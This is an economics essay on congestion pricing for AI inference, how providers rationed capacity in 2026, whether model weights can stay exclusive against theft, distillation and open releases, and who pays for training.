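The Cambridge economist Arthur Pigou described the problem in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920) with two roads between the same two towns, one wide but poor and the other good but narrow. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 6,000 people drive between the towns. The wide road always takes 60 minutes, and the narrow one takes a minute for every 100 cars on it. Drivers choose the narrow road until it also takes 60 minutes, which happens when all 6,000 are on it, so nobody gains from its better surface. If 3,000 of them took the wide road instead, their trip would still take 60 minutes, and the other 3,000 would arrive in 30.

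A toll worth 30 minutes of a driver's time produces that split. But drivers who stay on the narrow road pay a toll equal to the value of the time they save, so they are no better off than before. The whole gain is the toll revenue, and who benefits depends on how that money is used.

The economist Frank Knight replied in 1924 that a private owner of the narrow road would charge the toll without help from the state. An AI company is in this position, since it owns its capacity and keeps what it charges for using it.

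William Vickrey, who later won a Nobel prize, spent decades arguing that such charges should vary by the hour. He proposed higher rush-hour fares for the New York subway in 1952, and in 1969 he analysed a queue at a bottleneck, such as a bridge. The queue delays every driver without getting any more cars across. A toll that rises towards the busiest minute and then falls could remove the queue without reducing the number of cars that cross.

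Pinhas Naor's *The Regulation of Queue Size by Levying Tolls* (1969) moved the argument from roads to waiting lines. Customers arrive at random at a single server, see how long the line is, and either join or leave. Suppose being served is worth 12 cents to each customer, each second of waiting costs them 1 cent, and the server takes an average of one second per customer. Customers who think only of themselves join until the line has 12 people in it, because the twelfth still breaks even. If an average of one customer arrives per second, the group does best with a limit of four, which gains it 7.6 cents per second, compared with 5.1 cents with a limit of 12. A toll of 7.5 cents achieves this, because the fourth person still gains half a cent by joining and the fifth would lose half a cent.

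Naor also showed that a server who maximizes revenue charges too much. In this example, the owner earns the most by charging 9 cents, which limits the line to three. Knight's private owner therefore sets the right toll only if competitors hold the price down.

Haim Mendelson's *Pricing Computer Services* (1985) applied the same reasoning to a computer shared by many people in one organisation. Users in his model cannot see the queue, but they know the usual delay and send a job only if it is worth more to them than the price and the delay combined. He analysed price, load and capacity together because the right price depends on how much capacity the organisation has bought.

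### The toll for a simple queue

The congestion toll is easiest to work out for a single server. Suppose it can complete $m$ requests per second and receives $a$ per second, where $a$ is smaller than $m$. If requests arrive at random and vary in length in the standard way that queueing theory assumes, the average request spends

$$\frac{1}{m-a} \text{ seconds}$$

waiting and being served. Since $a$ requests arrive every second, users together spend $a/(m-a)$ seconds on the service for each second that passes. Raising $a$ slightly increases this total at the rate

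$$\frac{m}{(m-a)^2} = \frac{1}{m-a} + \frac{a}{(m-a)^2}.$$

The first term on the right is the time the new request itself takes, which its sender already considers. The second term is the extra delay for everyone else, which the sender has no reason to consider. The toll is that delay multiplied by the value of a second of time.

For a server that completes 100 requests per second, the numbers are as follows.

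| Requests arriving per second | Time each request takes (seconds) | Delay one more request adds for others (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 80 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| 90 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 95 | 0.2 | 3.8 |
| 99 | 1 | 99 |

At 99 requests per second, a user's request takes one second, so the user may send another without hesitation. But that request adds more than a minute and a half to other users' combined waiting time.

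Unlike this server, real AI services process requests in batches, and a real toll would have to depend on the tokens or memory each request uses. The toll would still be near zero for most of the day and rise steeply as the chips fill.

### What tolls can pay for

A provider can also buy more capacity. Let delay cost users $d$ cents per second, and let each unit of capacity, enough to complete one request per second, cost $k$ cents for every second the provider keeps it. The total cost per second is then

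$$km + \frac{da}{m-a}.$$

More capacity is worth buying until one more unit saves exactly as much delay as it costs:

$$k = \frac{da}{(m-a)^2}, \quad \text{so} \quad m = a + \sqrt{\frac{da}{k}}.$$

The right-hand side of the first equation is the congestion toll, so when capacity is at its best level, the toll equals the cost of a unit of capacity. Tolls bring in $ka$ and capacity costs $km$, so tolls recover the fraction $a/m$ of the cost.

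If delay costs 1 cent per second and a unit of capacity costs 0.9 cents, the results for three sizes of service are these:

| Requests per second | Best capacity | Time each request takes (seconds) | Share of capacity cost that tolls recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 100 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 900 | 932 | 0.03 | 97% |
| 9,000 | 9,100 | 0.01 | 99% |

The missing part is the cost of the slack that keeps the queue short. Larger services need proportionally less slack, so a large fleet of chips can nearly pay for itself through tolls, and a small one runs at a loss unless it charges something more. (In Buchanan's swimming club tolls covered the whole cost, because two pools with twice the members were exactly as good as one. Two separate queues are worse than one queue with both servers.)

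At the best capacity, tolls leave nothing for training, but during a shortage they raise far more than capacity costs. If the first service in the table still had capacity for 100 requests per second but 95 arrived, the toll would be 3.8 cents and would raise 361 cents per second, about four times the 90 cents the capacity costs. In a competitive market, that profit would pay for more chips. A provider with little competition might prefer to leave capacity short and keep collecting the profit.

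### Half price for patience

Developers who pay by the token can usually choose how quickly they get an answer. The main providers sell a *batch* tier, which returns results within a day at half the standard price. Some also sell a *flex* tier, which may be slow or unavailable at busy times, and a *priority* tier for faster answers. Zhu (2026), in *Spot Markets for AI Inference*, checked these prices on one large marketplace on 31 October 2026. The median batch and flex prices were half the standard price for the same model, and the median priority price was double.

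These tiers usefully sort customers by patience, but the ratios between their prices stay the same whether the chips are busy or idle. Priority costs four times as much as batch at every hour, while in the queue above, the toll at 90 requests per second is 45 times the toll at 50. Token prices need not vary as much as the toll, because they also cover costs that don't depend on load. But when the ratio is constant, customers can't learn from it that nine in the morning is a bad time to start a large job.

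DeepSeek came closer to a congestion price on 16 August 2026, when it began charging twice as much at peak hours as at other times. Rai (2026), in *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times*, reports that the company wanted "to allocate resources more reasonably" and to move work to quieter periods. Peak hours run from 9 am to noon and from 2 pm to 6 pm in Beijing, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek to introduce peak and off-peak pricing for its API* (2026). By late August they applied only from Monday to Friday. A New York office keeping normal hours therefore never pays the peak price, and its requests run when few people in China are using the chips.

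Only part of the increase was a charge for congestion. A million output tokens from DeepSeek's larger V4-Pro model had cost 87 cents. The new price was $3.96 at peak times and $1.98 at other times, so customers paid more than twice the old price even at night in China.

The price signal also does not reach everyone. APIYI (2026), which resells access to DeepSeek's models, told its customers that it would charge the peak price at all hours. This simplifies their bills but gives them no financial reason to move a job to the evening.

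### A price that follows the load

Zhu's paper examines what a provider would gain by changing the price of deferrable work every 15 minutes. On one public marketplace, the busiest hour of the day had 2.6 times the token volume of the quietest, averaged over 30 days. A provider cannot load a model's weights quickly enough to meet a sudden surge, so it keeps enough chips ready for the peak. With this demand pattern, a fleet just large enough for the peak is 69 per cent busy on average.

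Fast and slow work compete for the same chips, but fast work uses more capacity per token. In Zhu's simulated fleet, one copy of the medium-sized model produces about 4,200 tokens per second if every user is to get at least 50 per second, because that minimum limits the batch to 83 requests. When users can wait, it can run 256 requests at once and produce about 6,300 tokens per second. Each fast token therefore displaces about 1.5 tokens of deferrable work, compared with 1.24 for the small model and 1.40 for the large one. If the price of a fast tier ignores this difference, it understates how much capacity its users take from others.

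The best price for deferrable work turns out to be

$$p = \tfrac{1}{2}(\pi + C),$$

where $\pi$ is the price of fast service and $C$ is the cost of a deferrable token, including the value of whatever else the chips could have done. This is the same halfway rule by which the monopolist with the 20-dollar service arrived at 110 dollars, and it rests on the same assumption of evenly spread valuations. When chips are idle, $C$ is close to zero and the best price is about half of $\pi$, which matches the discount that providers offer. When chips are full, $C$ rises and so should the price.

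The half-price rate is therefore the one that earns a seller the most when it has spare chips. It is much higher than a congestion toll, which would be close to zero at such times. Zhu notes that a provider on a competitive exchange would ask only $C$. If the assumption about customers is right, the amount above $C$ measures the seller's market power.

A provider can charge less for work that can wait, because it can run the job in a quieter period. On a simulated day of high demand, the best peak-hour price for work due within 15 minutes was 78 per cent of the price of fast service. The figure was 68 per cent for work due within an hour and 53 per cent for work due within four hours. Because the models share chips, a surge in one model's traffic also raises prices for users of the others. In one busy hour, increasing the large model's load by half raised the best price of deferrable work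 on the two smaller models by 31 per cent.

Zhu then simulated a week on 512 chips serving three models. During the week, a model launch doubled demand for the largest model, and the electricity grid operator asked the data centre to cut its power use for two hours. Deferrable work had a two-hour deadline. A provider that charged a fixed half price, limited how much deferrable work it accepted, and never moved chips between models made a weekly profit of 344,100 dollars. Changing prices and moving chips together raised this to 369,800 dollars, or by 7.4 per cent.

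| Change from the fixed half-price policy | Gain in profit |
|---|---|
| Prices vary, chips stay put | 2.7% |
| Chips move between models, price fixed at half | 5.2% |
| Both, with forecasts of demand | 7.4% |

Most of the 7.4 per cent gain comes from moving chips, and prices alone bring in a little over a third. The gain also depends on the two unusual events. On the five ordinary days it was 2.5 per cent, nearly all from prices. On the launch day it was 38 per cent, because the fixed provider had too few chips on the popular model and raising the price of deferrable work could not help. About half of the week's gain came from avoiding penalties for failing to serve fast requests, which Zhu set at five times the price of the lost tokens. A provider whose customers tolerate a slow hour would gain less.

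The buyers of deferrable work did slightly better too. They got 526 billion tokens in the week, up from 495 billion under the fixed policy, which turned work away when its limit was full. The value they got beyond what they paid rose by 6.5 per cent, but their average wait rose from 11 to 15 minutes. Some real buyers would hold a job back in the hope of a lower price, but the simulated buyers do not.

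A market for deferrable work also helps people who need fast responses. A provider must keep spare chips in case it gets more fast requests than expected, and it can afford to keep more if it can sell their time when they would otherwise be idle. In Zhu's example, selling that time at half the price that would cover a chip's full cost lowered the optimal probability of running out of chips from 6–8 per cent to 3–4 per cent.

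### Rationing at Anthropic

Most individual users never see these prices. They pay a flat monthly fee for an allowance, so one more request costs them nothing until the allowance runs out. Then they have to wait or pay extra. This works well while most subscribers stay below their limits, but demand grew too fast for that in early 2026. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that weekly traffic on the OpenRouter marketplace rose from 0.4 trillion tokens in December 2024 to 27 trillion in March 2026, and attributes the surge to software agents that work through a task in many steps.

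Anthropic's subscribers have a five-hour usage allowance and a weekly one. In March 2026 the company first encouraged off-peak use by doubling the usage allowed outside 5 to 11 am Pacific time on weekdays. Days later, from 26 March, it also made sessions at peak hours use up the five-hour allowance faster, for free and paying users alike, but left the weekly allowance unchanged. The AI Economy's *Anthropic’s Demand Problem Is a Good Problem* (2026) reports that Thariq Shihipar, who works at Anthropic, expected about 7 per cent of users to hit limits they would not have hit before, especially those on the cheaper Pro plan. He advised them to run heavy background jobs at other times.

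This worked like a congestion toll, except that it drew on users' allowance instead of charging them money. A request at 8 am used up more of a subscriber's allowance than the same request at 8 pm, which gave the same incentive to wait as a higher price would. But it raised no money for Anthropic to buy chips, and it had no effect on anyone who would not have reached the limit.

Users also could not tell rationing from malfunction. On the same day, Anthropic released an update to Claude Code, its programming tool, with a fault that made the model repeatedly discard its earlier reasoning and use up allowances faster. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) describes weeks of complaints before the company traced the decline in quality to this and two other changes. Anthropic fixed the last of them by 20 April and reset everyone's limits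 on 23 April. Many subscribers suspected that it had been saving compute on purpose. The company denied deliberately degrading its models but said that demand had stretched its infrastructure, "particularly at peak hours". It said this four weeks after the peak-hour rule began, so the rule had at most eased the shortage.

On 4 April, Anthropic also stopped subscribers from running outside agent software such as OpenClaw on their flat fee, because some of them used more tokens than the fee covered, VentureBeat reports. Subscribers could still run it if they paid by the token. Anthropic also moved large business customers towards paying for what they used, which one analyst thought could triple the heaviest users' bills, according to Nolan. So it introduced usage-based prices for companies and agents, and kept limits for people with subscriptions.

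The limits lasted until early May, when the deal for Colossus 1 gave Anthropic over 220,000 more Nvidia chips. In *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*, Anthropic announced that it was ending the peak-hour reduction in Claude Code for the Pro and Max plans and doubling the five-hour limits. Gergely's *Did capacity shortages turn Anthropic hostile to devs?* reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said that month that Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth and seen something like eightyfold. A higher price would have slowed that growth, though it could not have supplied the extra chips by April. Access would then have depended on how much users were willing to pay instead of how much they had already used.

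Usage limits kept changing after the shortage eased. Anthropic raised weekly limits in Claude Code by 50 per cent from 13 May as a temporary promotion. At the end of August it announced that a permanent increase of 25 per cent would replace the promotion on 14 September. Reece (2026), a software developer, had to read the notice several times to see that it was bad news, because the new limit would be 17 per cent below the promotional one. On 30 October the company dropped the five-hour cap for verified subscribers on its 200-dollar plan but left their weekly limit unchanged, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026).

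### OpenAI closes the door

OpenAI ran short of capacity in September 2026, a week after it released GPT-6 Astra, a model that can operate a computer by itself. On 10 September it stopped accepting new subscribers to its 200-dollar Pro plan, which allowed 20 times the usage of the 20-dollar Plus plan, but existing subscribers kept their access. Osmonbekov (2026), in *OpenAI has paused its $200 ChatGPT sign-ups*, quotes Thibault Sottiaux, the head of product, who called the pause the smallest step that would keep access as broad as possible, since Pro put the most strain on the system. OpenAI had also paused Plus sign-ups in November 2023, when it had about a ninth of the computing power it reported for 2025.

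Closing sign-ups is like Buchanan's swimming club turning away new members when the pool is full. It protects existing members, but who gets a place depends on when they joined. Someone who signed up on 9 September and barely used the plan kept a place, while a company that would have paid 400 dollars on 11 September could not get one.

The plan reopened at the end of the month on different terms. New subscribers got about half the previous allowance for the same 200 dollars, with no five-hour cap, according to Keverenge (2026), in *ChatGPT’s $200 Pro plan is finally coming back*, and OpenAI argued that cheaper models would make up the difference. Existing subscribers were to lose half of their allowance on 30 October. A new 500-dollar plan offered the largest allowance and was the only Pro plan with access to a faster version of Astra (Constantin (2026), in *‘A new renaissance of creativity’*,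 describes the launch). Halving the allowance doubles the price of each token for anyone who uses all of it, so this was a price rise for heavy users only. Dropping the five-hour cap offset the rise in one respect, because heavy users could now use a week's allowance in one morning.

On 29 October, a day before the cut, OpenAI cancelled it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) announce that subscribers with the higher allowance would keep it, those with the lower one would have the higher one restored, and the 100-dollar and 500-dollar plans would get twice their previous allowance. More capacity may explain the reversal, but so may competition, since Anthropic relaxed the limits on its own 200-dollar plan a day later. Competing companies set usage limits partly in response to each other, as they would set prices.

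### The case for limits

Customers value a bill they can predict. Before DeepSeek's change, a company could look up the cost of a million words of output. The software developer paddo (2026) complains in *The Token Price Became a Timetable* that the cost now depends on the hour, the day, the reseller and whether a promotion is still running. The history of cloud computing offers some support for this complaint. Zhu recounts that Amazon began renting out spare machines at a fluctuating price in 2009 and at first let customers bid for them, but later replaced the bidding with smoother prices.

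Usage limits keep a subscriber's bill predictable but make the amount of service unpredictable. Claude subscribers in 2026 knew their monthly fee throughout, but the amount of work it bought changed in March, May and September, and for a while also depended on the hour. In November a judge allowed parts of a lawsuit over Anthropic's advertising of "5x or 20x more usage" to go ahead and dismissed others (Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic must face Claude Max ad claims, report says*). Whatever the court decides, customers learn little from a multiple when the company can change the limit it multiplies. They can plan more easily around a published timetable like DeepSeek's than around a changeable limit, and those who want a fixed price can buy from a reseller like APIYI that charges one.

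Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) offers a better argument for limits. It shows that when a regulator is unsure how people will respond to a price, a quantity limit is safer if the harm from excess use rises steeply, as delay does near full capacity. Suppose a provider sets its price expecting 90 requests per second at a server that can handle 100, and 99 arrive. The time each request takes goes from a tenth of a second to a full second, and at 101 the queue grows without end. A limit of 90 would have prevented this. A provider can sensibly use both, with prices to shift ordinary demand and a limit for the rare hour when the price is wrong. A provider that can change its prices every 15 minutes, as in Zhu's simulation, needs the limit less often.

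The most serious objection to congestion pricing is that it is unfair to poorer users. It gives capacity to those who will pay most, and people with more money will pay more for the same benefit. A law firm with an idle question can outbid a student who needs help with homework. Under a usage limit, by contrast, every subscriber to a plan gets the same share.

Limits are equal only within a plan, however, and companies charge more for higher ones. A 200-dollar subscriber gets many times the usage of a 20-dollar subscriber. When Anthropic tightened its limits in March, the people most likely to notice were on the cheaper paid plan. Peak pricing may even help users with little money and flexible hours, since they can work at half price in the evening.

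A price can also leave nobody worse off if the money goes back to the users. Suppose ten subscribers share a service that can answer 100 requests in a busy hour. One is a programmer with 55 requests, each worth 50 cents to her. The other nine have ten requests each, worth 5 cents per request. With a limit of ten requests per person, the service creates 9.50 dollars of value. With a price of 5 cents per request, the programmer runs all 55, and the others, who are indifferent at that price, use the remaining 45. The value rises to 29.75 dollars, and the service collects 5 dollars. If it returns 50 cents to each subscriber, the nine are as well off as they were under the limit, and the programmer is 20.25 dollars better off.

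The refund rises with the price, so each subscriber could always afford the ten requests that a limit would have allowed. In effect, every subscriber owns an equal share of the busy hour and may sell it. The reply to the fairness objection therefore depends on the refund, which no company has reason to pay in cash. Anthropic's March rule unintentionally came close to such a refund, because it charged more at peak hours but took no money. A provider could go further by giving every subscriber the same peak-hour allowance and buying back whatever they do not use.

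Weitzman returned to the question in 1977, asking when rationing gets a good to the people who need it most. He found that equal rations do better than prices when people's needs are similar and their incomes are far apart, and that prices do better when needs differ widely. AI use includes both situations. Ordinary chat costs little to serve, and people's need for it is fairly similar. In August 2026 OpenAI removed the limit on text chats for free users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Drops ChatGPT Limits for Free Users and Upgrades Paid Tiers* (2026). Use of coding agents ranges from nothing to thousands of dollars' worth of tokens a month, and five weeks after removing the chat limit, OpenAI had to close its plan for heavy users. Free or equal access therefore suits ordinary chat, while peak prices suit coding agents.

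## Whether weights can be kept exclusive

A provider can charge a congestion toll even for a model that anyone may download, because the toll pays for time on its chips. To earn more than the cost of serving its customers, it has to stop them from getting equally good weights elsewhere. A swimming club would have the same problem if the council opened a free pool next door. People who call AI a club good assume that developers can prevent this, while people who call it a public good expect them to fail.

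### A model and a level of ability

A developer can restrict access to its own model by guarding its servers, signing contracts with the cloud companies that host it and checking who opens an account. But once any other developer publishes an equally good model, everyone can use the same capabilities, however well the first developer guarded its weights.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could build complete exploits, programs that take advantage of security flaws, without human help. It gave access only to trusted defenders, who used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. Five months later, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that similarly capable models had arrived. Its example was GLM-5.3, whose weights the Chinese developer Z.ai had published, so the capability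 spread without anyone having to steal Mythos Preview. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial reason to draw attention to GLM-5.3, but it was also admitting that it had lost its own lead.

### How exclusion fails

The most obvious way to lose exclusive control of weights is through theft or a leak. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and about a week later someone posted them online. Even the weights of Kimi K2.6, a far larger model, would just about fit on a laptop's disk. Good security makes theft less likely but cannot recover copies that have already spread.

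A developer can also lose much of the value of its weights through the answers it sells, even if nobody steals the weights themselves. *Distillation* means training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. Laboratories routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, and a rival can do it too for the price of the tokens. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a heavy legitimate user could match, so a limit on each account's usage would not have stopped them.

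According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways round its access restrictions to collect outputs. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, later accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. The accusers are competitors and officials of a rival government, and the number of exchanges does not show how much they helped the Chinese companies. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Moonshot's Kimi K3 lagged so far behind American models at exploiting security flaws. That would make sense if the American models refused most requests of this kind, because a model distilled from them would have few such answers to learn from.

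Anthropic reported more large-scale attempts to distil its models in October 2026 and added new defences. According to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, the company stopped users from altering a conversation's history, which had helped them extract the model's reasoning, and isolated its models from one another more strictly. Hiding a model's reasoning keeps it from rivals, though it also prevents customers from checking their bills. Rivals can still learn something from the answers a provider sells. By mid-October, the US government had taken little direct action on distillation. Zhou notes that it had not responded to the accusations by putting any Chinese developer of open models on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to named foreign organisations.

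Rivals also match leading models through their own research, usually with less computation than the leader used. In Epoch AI's data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scores 148 on an index that combines many benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150, and the difference is well within the margin of error. Epoch AI estimates that training took about $5.8 \times 10^{24}$ calculations for Kimi K2.5 and $6.6 \times 10^{25}$ for GPT-5, or 11 times as many, although it calls the GPT-5 figure speculative. Moonshot could have reduced its computation that much through better methods of its own, other people's published research, distillation or some mix of these, but outsiders cannot tell which.

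In 2026, however, an ability usually became public because a developer chose to publish the weights. Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Amazon all released the weights of large models, sometimes after a short delay. Z.ai considered GLM-5.3 so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it delayed the weights by two weeks for safety work and let selected security partners use the model first (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and promised to publish the weights by 4 November (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026).

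### How far behind the open models are

The lag between the best closed and the best open models shows how long a level of ability stays exclusive. The newest general figure comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which uses an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that keeps the same scale over time. For each major open model, Raschka measures the time from the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high to the day the open model's weights became public.

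Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November 2026, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 64 days earlier. Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open model on 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. By then the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had reached 368, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

The lag grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model, so measuring it on release day gives its lowest value. If each new best open model came out 64 days behind, and one arrived every six months, the average lag would be about 64 + 91 = 155 days, or five months.

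Epoch AI estimates that the best open models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. This test is generous to open models, because one passes if it beats the closed model in as few as 5 per cent of resampled versions of the data. When Epoch AI required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the average lag rose to six months. Its earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can finish and gets a lag of about 4.4 months.

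Open models used to be further behind closed ones at hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on 70 short security tasks and on simulated networks, one of which takes 32 steps to attack, or about 20 hours for a human expert. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks. On the 32-step network, it got as far as a model nearly seven months older. The lag had been 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. In December 2026, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* found that the gap had "broadly held". On three new simulated networks, Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on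 cyber* measured the gap in October on Epoch AI's own index of hacking ability, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model.

| Source | What it compares | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability, daily average | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, daily average | January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| Mozilla | Length of task | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
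| Raschka | General ability, best open model | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| AISI | Hacking | Open models of January to September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| AISI | Hacking | Mid-2026 | 4–7 months |
| Barry | Hacking | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

Open-weight models' lag behind closed models in general ability has risen and fallen but not disappeared. By Raschka's method, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at its release in January 2025, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in mid-2026, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind that November. Epoch AI's average lag, however, grew in early 2026. The lag in hacking shrank between 2025 and mid-2026.

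The true lag may be longer. Epoch AI says that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong that covers 17 benchmarks, puts the lag at 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 on public ones. Laboratories also have unreleased models, so a developer may have had an ability to itself for some time before it sold any access.

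Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, objects to treating the gap as a single number because that hides which abilities the models have. Estimates of the gap do vary a good deal by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open models were about seven months behind on a benchmark of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. But on another Artificial Analysis index, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 in October, ahead of Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58.

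### Ten holders

These lags come from a world in which several developers publish their models as a matter of policy. Suppose instead that nobody meant to publish, that ten developers held some ability, and that each had a 5 per cent chance per year of letting it out, whether by theft, by a leak or by a change of mind. (The 5 per cent is an invented figure.) Each developer then has a 95 per cent chance of keeping the ability in. If the ten chances are independent, the chance that at least one developer lets it out within a year is

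$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40.$$

| Developers that hold the ability | Chance of release within one year | Chance of release within three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 14% |
| 3 | 14% | 37% |
| 10 | 40% | 79% |
| 20 | 64% | 95% |

Halving each developer's risk from 5 to 2.5 per cent lowers the one-year figure for ten developers from 40 to about 22 per cent. Halving the number of developers has almost exactly the same effect. A new ability usually starts with one holder, so the early risk is below 40 per cent. If there is one holder in the first quarter of the year, three in the second, six in the third and ten in the fourth, the total is five holder-years, and the chance of release during the year is $1 - 0.95^5$, or about 23 per cent.

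Independence is a strong assumption, because developers buy the same software, hire from the same pool of people and face the same attackers. Suppose that in 2 per cent of years a flaw in a shared supplier exposes all ten developers' weights, and that each developer's total annual risk is still 5 per cent, with the remainder independent of the others. The chance of at least one release in a year is then 28 per cent. It would be 5 per cent if the ten always failed together and 50 per cent if no two ever failed in the same year.

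For the same average risk, an ability is more likely to get out when the risk differs between developers. If nine developers were certain to keep it private and the tenth had a 50 per cent chance of letting it out, the average risk would still be 5 per cent, but the chance of a release would be 50 per cent. The current situation is similar, because Moonshot and Z.ai routinely publish their flagship models. Once either of them catches up, an ability is very likely to become public, almost regardless of how careful the other developers are.

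### Released weights and rented chips

A developer that sells access but keeps its weights private can watch for misuse, improve its safeguards, close an account or withdraw the model. It can also publish the weights later. AISI points out that a developer permanently gives up these controls when it publishes its weights, because anyone can then remove the safeguards, pass copies on and run them on private machines that nobody monitors.

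Chips, unlike weights, cannot be copied. Sastry and colleagues add that large-scale computing is hard to hide, since it takes thousands of chips in one place and a great deal of power, and that officials can measure it. A few companies also dominate chip design, chip manufacture and the machines that print chips, so a government with influence over those companies can control who gets chips. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China.

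A company that cannot import chips can still rent them in another country. The US Commerce Department introduced a new rule in November 2026. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes it as part of a clampdown by the government and American AI companies on tactics that Chinese developers had long relied on. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that new restrictions on access to overseas data centres and tighter defences against distillation at OpenAI and Anthropic were delaying flagship models such as Z.ai's GLM-5.5. Because both measures tightened at about the same time, it is unclear from the delays which matters more.

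Moonshot expects that losing all its overseas computing power would lengthen the time between its major releases from the usual six months to 12 or more, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If no other developer filled the gap and each new Kimi still came out 64 days behind, the average lag would rise from about five months to about eight. The chip rules can therefore extend the period of exclusion, but only by delaying future models.

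Control over chips also weakens with time. Sastry and colleagues warn that restrictions encourage smuggling and other evasion, and that better algorithms reduce the computing a given ability needs. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer graphics cards were a year or less behind the best models. The scarce chips stay as excludable as ever, but within a year or so people no longer need them to get the same abilities. Catalini, an economist at MIT, thinks that AI models are hard to protect and easy to learn from, so profits go to whoever owns the bottleneck, which for now is chips and data centres. But he expects high prices to attract new producers of those too, even if building capacity takes years.

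A column in Lawfare concludes that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle", and that governments should prepare for a world in which everyone has a model as good as Mythos 5 on a desk computer. If AISI's comparison with Kimi K3.1 Pro is right, a model that good became available to everyone in about five months. Running one on a desk computer will take longer, since the much older Kimi K2.6 already needs 500 gigabytes of memory. The column is probably right that exclusion eventually fails, but a delay of a few months can still be useful. AISI describes the lag as time for people who defend computer systems to prepare.

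### How long a lead lasts

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that a frontier developer's new ability stays exclusive for two to six months, judging by public benchmarks, or perhaps eight to ten, judging by private ones. That is long enough to sell access to it, because a developer that releases a better model every few months always has an ability that nobody can download. It is too short for a club or paid service that depends on one model's abilities staying exclusive for years.

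Estimates of how far open models lag behind laboratories' own models vary widely because the best-known figures measure the wrong interval. A better measure would start on the day a laboratory first had an ability internally and end on the day an open model matched it on a test whose questions neither developer had seen. Laboratories know the first date but seldom publish it.

The new American restrictions will be tested in 2027. If Moonshot publishes its next flagship on its usual schedule, around the spring, and the model is again two or three months behind, the chip rules and the defences against distillation will have done little to prolong exclusion. If Kimi K3.1 Pro is still the best open model in November 2027, the lag by Raschka's measure will be about 14 months.

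## Who pays to train a model that anyone can copy

Within two to six months of a new ability's release, people can usually download a model that is about as good at it, and competition then pushes the ability's price down to the cost of running it. That price doesn't cover any of the cost of training, and in normal times neither does a congestion toll.

### Three customers and one model

Suppose a model costs 80 million dollars to train and next to nothing to copy. Three companies want it. One values it at 50 million dollars, another at 30 million and the smallest at 20 million. Together they value it at 100 million, so training it would create a gain of 20 million.

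If the developer charges only what a copy costs, all three companies get the model and the developer loses 80 million. It has to charge more to break even, but no single price raises enough.

| Price to each company (million dollars) | Companies that buy | Revenue (million dollars) | Shortfall (million dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 80 |
| 20 | 3 | 60 | 20 |
| 30 | 2 | 60 | 20 |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 30 |

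At a price of 30 million dollars, the smallest company does not buy the model, although its copy would have cost nothing to make. The other two pay 60 million in total. If that is the most the developer expects to earn and training costs more, it will not train the model, and none of the three companies will get it. With thousands of customers instead of three, any price above the cost of copying excludes someone.

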